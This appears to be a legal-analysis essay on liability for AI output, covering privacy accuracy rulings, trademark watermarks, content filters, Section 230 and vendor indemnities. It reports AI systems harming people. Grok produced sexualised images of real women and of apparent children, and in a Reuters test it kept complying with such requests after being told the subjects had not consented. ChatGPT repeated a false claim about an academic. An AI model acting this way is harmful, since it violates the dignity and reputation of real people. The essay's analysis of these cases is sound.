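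Canada's regulators ruled on accuracy in May 2026, in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). The federal and Alberta authorities found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. British Columbia found a violation only where someone used an answer to make a decision about a person or where another organisation received the answer. Quebec found no violation, because its rule covers only decisions and the evidence showed none.

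The Canadian laws require information only to be accurate enough for its purpose, so the standard is higher for a job application than for a wedding speech. OpenAI had never measured how accurate the two models were about people, so users could not judge whether an answer was accurate enough for their purpose. Its warning was in small grey type at the bottom of the page. When the investigators questioned a false claim about an academic, ChatGPT repeated it.

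OpenAI has since reported that its models correctly answered between 15.5% and 70% of the questions about people in the PersonQA test without web access. The newer GPT-5-Thinking did much better on a different test, writing short biographies. OpenAI put its error rate there at 1.0% with web access and 3.7% without. However, those biographies were of notable people, about whom far more has been written than about Holmen.

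The federal regulator treated the accuracy complaint as conditionally resolved, partly because OpenAI had retired the old models and now masks many personal details before training. The investigators did not test the later models themselves.

### Sexualised images of real people

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users publicly on the social network X. Around New Year 2026, people used it to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

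The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York that January. She alleges that Grok kept producing sexualised pictures of her after she objected, including one made from a photograph taken when she was 14. She argues that Grok is a dangerously designed product. The right of publicity, the traditional US law of likeness, fits her case less well because it mainly covers commercial uses of a person's name or face, such as advertisements.

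The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real photographs. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

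These duties do not fully cover image generators. The Act criminalizes publishing the picture, not making it. The removal duty applies mainly to sites built around users' own posts, which includes X but may not include a stand-alone generator. The Act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably excludes many of the pictures of women in bikinis that Grok produced.

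### Known images and new ones

Software can find copies of a known image with a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. PDQ, which Meta published in 2019, shrinks the image, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and turns them into 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of these bits on average. Two pictures usually count as the same if they differ in 31 bits or fewer.

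StopNCII, a British service, computes an image's hash on the victim's own device and sends only the hash to participating platforms, so the victim does not have to hand over the picture. The platforms can then look for copies. Hash matching therefore works well against reposts of an image that somebody has already reported, and the Take It Down Act's duty to remove known copies requires little more.

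If a user asks Grok for another picture of St. Clair in a different pose, the new picture will have a different hash, so a filter that looks for the first picture's hash will miss it. Detecting the new picture requires a classifier that recognises nudity, a child or a real person's face.

The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its proposed law on child sexual abuse online puts the false alarm rate of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hashing system, at no more than one in 50 billion. It also reports that a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn found 80% of the illegal images in a test collection, and that 99.9% of the images it flagged were illegal.

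The second figure would be much lower on an ordinary service. If half of the test images were illegal, Thorn's results imply a false alarm rate of about 0.08%. At that rate, only about one flag in eleven would be correct on a service where one image in 10,000 is illegal.

Consent is a further difficulty with adults, because the same picture can be lawful if the person agreed to it. But a service that edits photographs can avoid having to check for consent by refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded picture. This would inconvenience some consenting adults and swimwear sellers, but the inconvenience is small compared with the harm it prevents.

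X announced a rule of this kind for Grok in mid-January 2026. Reuters reporters then asked Grok to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so the failure was specific to Grok.

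### Watermarks in generated pictures

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some versions of the model were trained on pictures with watermarks from Getty or its iStock brand, and occasionally added similar watermarks to the images they generated. In November 2025 the High Court found that a few of these watermarks infringed Getty's trademarks.

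Under UK law, using an identical mark for identical goods infringes without proof of confusion, while using a similar one generally infringes only if confusion is likely. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore examined individual pictures. Some iStock watermarks were clear enough to count as identical, but others were distorted, and for those she had to consider whether an average customer was likely to be confused. She rejected Stability's argument that users were responsible for the watermarks, because Stability had controlled the training.

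She called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". They covered only older versions of the model, because Getty had no evidence that anyone in the UK had obtained a watermark from the newer ones in ordinary use. She also rejected Getty's claim that the watermarks had damaged its reputation.

A provider could catch most such watermarks with a stored list of registered names. Software would read any lettering in the picture and compare it with the list, allowing for a few wrong letters. "GETY IMAGEE" is two edits away from "GETTY IMAGES", so a tolerance of two would catch it. The same tolerance is too loose for short names. "Stock" is only one edit away from "iStock", so the filter would also block pictures of warehouse signs with the word "Stock" on them.

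Removing watermarked pictures before training is less reliable. According to Stability's description of some early versions, their later training used only pictures with an estimated watermark probability below 50%. Watermarked pictures that the detector wrongly scored below that threshold would still be included, and an earlier stage of training had already used unfiltered data.

Even perfect detection of marks would not establish whether their use infringes. The same logo can be lawful in an illustration for a news story about the company and unlawful on the label of a counterfeit handbag. Confusion depends on what is for sale, who buys it and how carefully they look, and the picture may show none of this. An invented brand name may also confuse customers even though it differs too much from any registered mark for the list to catch it. The provider can, however, block all watermarks belonging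 to other companies without judging confusion, because a picture generator has hardly any good reason to add them.

### How much a stored list can catch

A stored list can catch a larger share of the harm in trademark law than in personal data or likeness law. The marks exist before the model produces anything, and the list finds exact and slightly distorted copies, although someone still has to judge many of the matches.

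Intimate images come second. A list of hashes can stop much of the reposting, which causes a large part of the harm to victims, but it cannot stop a picture the first time it appears.

False personal data ranks last because the list of reported falsehoods is empty until somebody complains, and the model can then repeat the same falsehood in other words. The last two swap places for a company that generates pictures but does not host them. Almost all of its pictures are new, so a hash list would catch almost none of them, while a list of reported falsehoods would still stop some repetitions.

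## Does installing a safeguard reduce legal liability?

A safeguard reduces liability most in defamation, where reasonable care can defeat a negligence claim. It is no defence to direct patent infringement or a civil export violation, although it can lower the penalty. Liability for induced patent infringement and trade secret misappropriation depends on what the provider knew or had reason to know, so a safeguard that detects a problem can increase the provider's liability if the provider ignores the problem.

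### What triggers liability

| Claim | Fault required | Effect of a reasonable filter |
|---|---|---|
| Direct patent infringement | None | No defence, but makes extra damages less likely |
| Civil export violation | None | No defence, but can lower the penalty |
| Criminal export violation | Wilfulness | Good evidence against wilfulness |
| Inducing patent infringement | Knowledge of the patent and of the infringement | Evidence against intent, unless the filter found the problem and nobody acted |
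| Trade secret misappropriation | Knowledge or reason to know | Much the same, but suspicious facts may be enough for liability |
| Defamation of a private person | Usually negligence | Can defeat the claim |
| Defamation of a public figure | Actual malice | Helps, but much less after a specific complaint |

Where liability does not require fault, a filter helps mainly by preventing some violations. It can also affect how much a company pays for the others. US courts can triple patent damages, but generally do so only for wilful infringement. If a reasonable royalty is $200,000, a filter does not reduce that sum, but evidence that the company tried to avoid infringing makes an award of $600,000 less likely.

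In defamation, a filter can decide the case. Lawyers sometimes describe negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost $B$ is less than the harm it would prevent, which is the reduction in probability $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a provider gives 10 million answers a year that accuse a named person of something, and checking each one against its sources costs 0.2 cents, or $20,000 in total. If the check would prevent five false accusations that each do $50,000 of harm, or $250,000 in total, omitting it looks careless. Courts do not decide libel cases by this kind of calculation, but the example shows why omitting a safeguard becomes harder to defend as safeguards get cheaper and the provider's competitors adopt them.

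The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads *Walters v. OpenAI* as a sign that developers with robust safeguards and clear warnings may defeat defamation claims. That is a fair reading, although it also helped OpenAI that the person who read the answer did not believe it. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may ask whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying its model, or in failing to correct errors after being notified of them. Under that approach, the company's records of its testing and corrections would be central evidence.

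### When checking creates knowledge

Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a New York federal court ruled for CompuServe in a libel case because the company had not reviewed the content it carried. In 1995 a New York state court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, which increased its liability, partly because Prodigy used software to screen messages for offensive language. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, largely to remove this penalty for moderation, but the statute does not protect anyone from patent claims and may not cover AI output.

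A provider that compares its answers with patents may learn of a patent it would otherwise never have seen. If it then encourages customers to use the patented process, the search helps prove that the provider induced their infringement. If its own agent carries out the process, the search helps prove wilfulness. A provider that finds the patent and changes the answer usually avoids both problems.

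If only one in a hundred automatic patent flags is correct, a flag gives the provider little reason to believe that a particular answer leads to infringement. That changes once an engineer or lawyer confirms the match. For trade secrets, "reason to know" is a lower standard, so an unconfirmed flag that identifies a document marked confidential could be enough to meet it.

Complaints give a provider knowledge more reliably than flags do because they identify a particular problem. If the adhesive maker proves to a provider that the model is disclosing the maker's secret curing temperature, the provider can hardly claim not to know about later disclosures. Adding a filter at that point reduces the provider's risk. If the provider logs further disclosures without trying to stop them, the log would be damaging evidence.

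### Wilful blindness

A provider cannot always avoid liability by choosing not to look for infringement. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a deep fryer made by SEB, using one sold abroad that had no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge, so the company was liable for inducing patent infringement.

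Most AI providers, by contrast, know only that some of a billion answers probably lead to infringement, which is not the same as believing that a particular patent covers a particular answer. US patent law also prevents patent owners from using a company's failure to get a lawyer's opinion as proof of wilful or induced infringement. But a policy of avoiding knowledge of patents has risks. In *Motiva Patents v. HTC* (2019), a Texas federal court allowed a claim to continue based on the allegation that HTC had forbidden its employees to read other people's patents.

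Defamation law makes a similar distinction between failing to investigate a story, which does not by itself prove actual malice, and deliberately avoiding the truth, which can. A provider that closed its complaints address because so many of the complaints were correct would have a weak defense.

Fault also matters when a user commits a crime with a model's help. Henderson and colleagues think a developer is probably not liable for aiding the crime just because it knows in general that its model gives dangerous advice. They rely partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social networks had aided a terrorist attack through their ordinary features. Wilful blindness might be enough for liability if the company knew of specific incidents. Telling the staff who train a model that it must always help, with no exception for crimes, might also be enough.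 A written rule to refuse such requests is easy to add and removes that argument.

### Credit for finding export violations

Export regulators reward companies that look for violations. The Commerce Department's penalty guidelines count an effective compliance programme in a company's favour. In the most serious civil cases, the starting penalty can be as high as the statutory maximum, but only half that if the company reported the violation itself. The State Department may also reduce a penalty after a voluntary disclosure, and may treat a failure to report as a reason for a higher one. Its rules make reporting compulsory for transfers of military technical data to China and certain other countries.

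In its guidance, the Commerce Department tells exporters not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to stop customers from discussing what a product is for. A provider that deliberately avoided learning where its users were would be doing something similar.

Under export law, a conversation log can help a provider find and report an export that it would be liable for anyway. In a patent case, the same log may give the patent owner evidence of the provider's knowledge that it could not otherwise get. A provider that handles military data should keep the log and act on it, because ignorance is no defence to a civil export penalty.

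### Section 230 and AI output

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The immunity doesn't depend on whether the service was careful, so where it applies, the service doesn't need a safeguard to avoid liability.

The phrase "somebody else" is a difficulty for AI companies because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as its provider, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). A chatbot that makes up a criminal conviction has created the accusation. Reason reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, believes it does not protect such output. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court hearing in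 2023.

The opposing argument, that a model's words derive from other people's text and the user's prompt, is reasonable when the model repeats a passage from either. It is too broad as a general rule, because a reporter who invents a story is still its author, despite having learned from other people's writing.

### Quotation, summary and human feedback

Henderson and colleagues show that whether a safeguard reduces liability may depend on how a company builds its system. A service that displays only exact quotations resembles a search engine, which courts have usually protected. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result joined text from two neighbouring court cases, which put a man's name beside the words "indecency with a child". An appeals court ruled for Google because all the text came from another website.

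Section 230 immunity for quotations has limits. If a system takes a web page's list of things not to do during a seizure and presents it as advice, the harm comes from the context the system added. Quoting also does not prevent copyright claims, which Section 230 does not cover.

A summary based on retrieved pages is harder to classify. A company has a good argument for immunity if the summary restates a page's content, but a weak one if it adds an accusation that isn't in any of the pages, as the Wolf River summary did when it invented a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general. Checking each claim against its source therefore prevents false statements and strengthens the argument for immunity by keeping the remaining statements closer to other people's content.

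Some safeguards may weaken the immunity. Companies hire people to write and rate sample answers so that a model becomes more accurate and less harmful. Henderson and colleagues point out that this makes the output look more like the company's own speech than training on users' ratings would. But users can manipulate their ratings, so training on them may produce a less safe model even though it is legally safer. Since immunity for a chatbot's own sentences is doubtful anyway, it isn't worth giving up a good safeguard to preserve it.

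Henderson and colleagues think a website that only hosts other companies' chatbots probably has immunity under Section 230, while the chatbots' developers may not. A model that runs entirely on a user's own device may fall outside the statute, because it covers services that give multiple users access to a server.

### Rulings and bills since 2024

No court has explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output, according to the Daily Journal. Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, raised several defences to a lawsuit but did not invoke Section 230.

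The closest rulings concern social networks. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts two uses of generative AI that federal courts in California have considered:

- In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the court held that using AI to moderate content did not cost X its immunity.
- In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the courts found that using AI to enhance or revise advertisements might fall outside it.

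This distinction makes sense because removing a post leaves the remaining posts unchanged, while rewriting an advertisement can add the false claim that leads to a lawsuit. A chatbot's output filter resembles X's moderation, but the answers it lets through are still the company's own product.

An appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that TikTok engaged in its own expressive activity when it recommended a dangerous video to a child. If recommending an existing video can fall outside Section 230 immunity, writing a new sentence should fall outside it more easily. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least when a company asks them to dismiss a case early.

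Losing at that stage now costs more on the US west coast. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial court denies it immunity (Cope, 2026). A provider with a valid immunity defence could therefore pay for years of litigation before an appeals court accepts it. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope calls the ruling misguided in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical.

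Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have expressly excluded generative AI from Section 230 immunity, but it did not pass. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over AI systems under product liability rules. Liability would then depend more on whether the developer could reasonably have built a safer system than on who counts as the speaker.

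### Patents and trade secrets under Section 230

Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, so a provider cannot use the statute as a defence to a patent, copyright or federal trademark claim. The statute also does not prevent federal criminal prosecutions, including those for wilful export violations.

Section 230 can, however, block federal trade secret claims. Its intellectual property exception does not apply to them because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 provides that it is not an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes. In *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), a federal court in Massachusetts relied on this provision to dismiss a trade secret claim over user reviews on Glassdoor's website.

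Whether Section 230 blocks a state trade secret claim depends on the court. The Ninth Circuit limits the statute's intellectual property exception to federal law, so Section 230 can block state claims there. Some other appeals courts also apply the exception to state law. Section 230 protects an AI provider only if the secret counts as someone else's information. Immunity is plausible for a search assistant that quotes a leaked web page, but much less so for a chatbot that works out the secret and explains it in new words.

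### Vendor indemnities

Many AI companies promise to defend business customers against intellectual property claims and pay any resulting damages. This promise moves the cost of a claim to the AI company but does not make the customer's conduct lawful. It generally does not cover users of free versions, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

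| Vendor | Patents | Trade secrets | Defamation | Must filters stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, but not for practising an invention contained in an output | Probably | No | No express condition |
| OpenAI | Yes, with exclusions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, with exclusions | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover claims that an output violates "any third-party intellectual property right". The 2023 version named trade secrets, which this broader phrase probably includes. But the terms exclude practising a patented invention, which removes protection many customers would want. A farm that used Claude to write the infringing sprinkler script from the earlier example would not be covered when it ran the script.

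OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, cover output from its programming interface and from ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. A customer loses this cover if it disabled, ignored or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement expressly counts patents and trade secrets as intellectual property rights, but the output indemnity excludes output that the customer modifies or combines with other companies' products. The farm would run the script with its own probes and valves, so OpenAI could probably refuse to pay too.

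Microsoft's promise, the Customer Copyright Commitment, extends beyond copyright. Microsoft (2023) said the first version also covered patents, trade secrets and the right of publicity, but not defamation. Under Microsoft's current product terms, customers lose this protection if they disable or evade the filters. Law Insider's *Common use of By Microsoft Clause in Contracts* reproduces the company's basic duty to defend, which covers misappropriation of trade secrets and direct infringement of patents and other rights. The clause does not mention induced infringement, and it applies only to products that the customer has not combined with anything else.

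Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers who build their own applications on its Azure OpenAI service to instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test whether it reproduces other people's content, and keep a report of the results. For open-ended text generation, they must also turn on the filters for protected text and jailbreaks. A customer that makes a claim must prove it complied. For GitHub products, the customer must set the duplicate filter to "Block" or follow the licences of any code the filter matches.

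Google sets similar conditions. A copy of its clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* excludes customers who disable filters or source citations, and those who keep using an output after the rights holder complains. Google Cloud lists the services covered, including generally available versions of Gemini on its Vertex AI platform.

These conditions do little to prevent patent and trade secret violations. Microsoft's protected-text filter, for example, detects only known text. But a customer who keeps the filter on can qualify for help with a trade secret claim, and may lose that help by switching it off, even if the filter could not have caught the secret.

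All three vendors also exclude customers who knew or should have known that their use of an output would infringe, which narrows the protection against trade secret claims. Trade secret liability normally requires much the same knowledge, so in most cases where the customer is liable, the vendor can argue that the exclusion applies. The protection is therefore useful mainly because the vendor pays to defend the customer against weak claims.

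In other cases, customers may even have to compensate the vendor. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defines "Customer Content" to include the model's outputs and requires customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to it. A business that publishes a defamatory answer could therefore have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own. The agreement also makes customers solely responsible for complying with export law when they use the service. They may not enter information that needs a government licence for export, so the truck maker could not upload its confidential repair manual.

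### Safe harbours, notice duties and protected tests

A safe harbour would protect a provider from some or all damages if its safeguards passed an independent test. This would give companies a clear reason to invest in safeguards, unlike the present law on direct patent infringement. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 similarly offered developers protection from certain lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published technical information about their models. Henderson and colleagues' proposal to judge companies by standard practices for reducing false statements would have a similar effect in defamation law.

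A safe harbour leaves the victim with the loss when the tested safeguard fails. This would happen often in patent law, where even the best AI agents frequently miss an infringed patent. Providers would also build their systems to pass the test, which might not include the way users phrase requests a year later. A safe harbour is easier to justify if it limits only damages and lets victims get a court order to stop the harm.

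Another approach would make providers liable only if they failed to act promptly after a complaint. US copyright law already has a similar system for material that users upload to websites. The approach suits defamation fairly well, because the victim can identify the false claim and the provider can block it however it is worded.

But the cheapest way for a provider to comply with a notice duty is to remove whatever anyone complains about, including true reports of crimes. Penalties for dishonest complaints would help only if victims of wrongful removal could afford to sue. A notice duty would also do little for export control, because it may be that nobody outside the conversation knows the provider gave controlled data to a foreign user. Trade secret owners would have to reveal a secret to get it blocked.

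Congress could also bar the use of a company's own test results against it in court. US lenders already have a similar privilege for tests that look for discrimination in their lending, provided they correct the likely violations they find. Extending this to AI providers would let them search patents or audit their models' answers without creating evidence for a future opponent. It would also deprive victims of what may be their only proof that the company knew about a problem. Requiring companies to fix problems promptly, as the lending rule does, partly answers this objection, but a court would still have to decide whether the fix was adequate without letting the victim see everything the test found.
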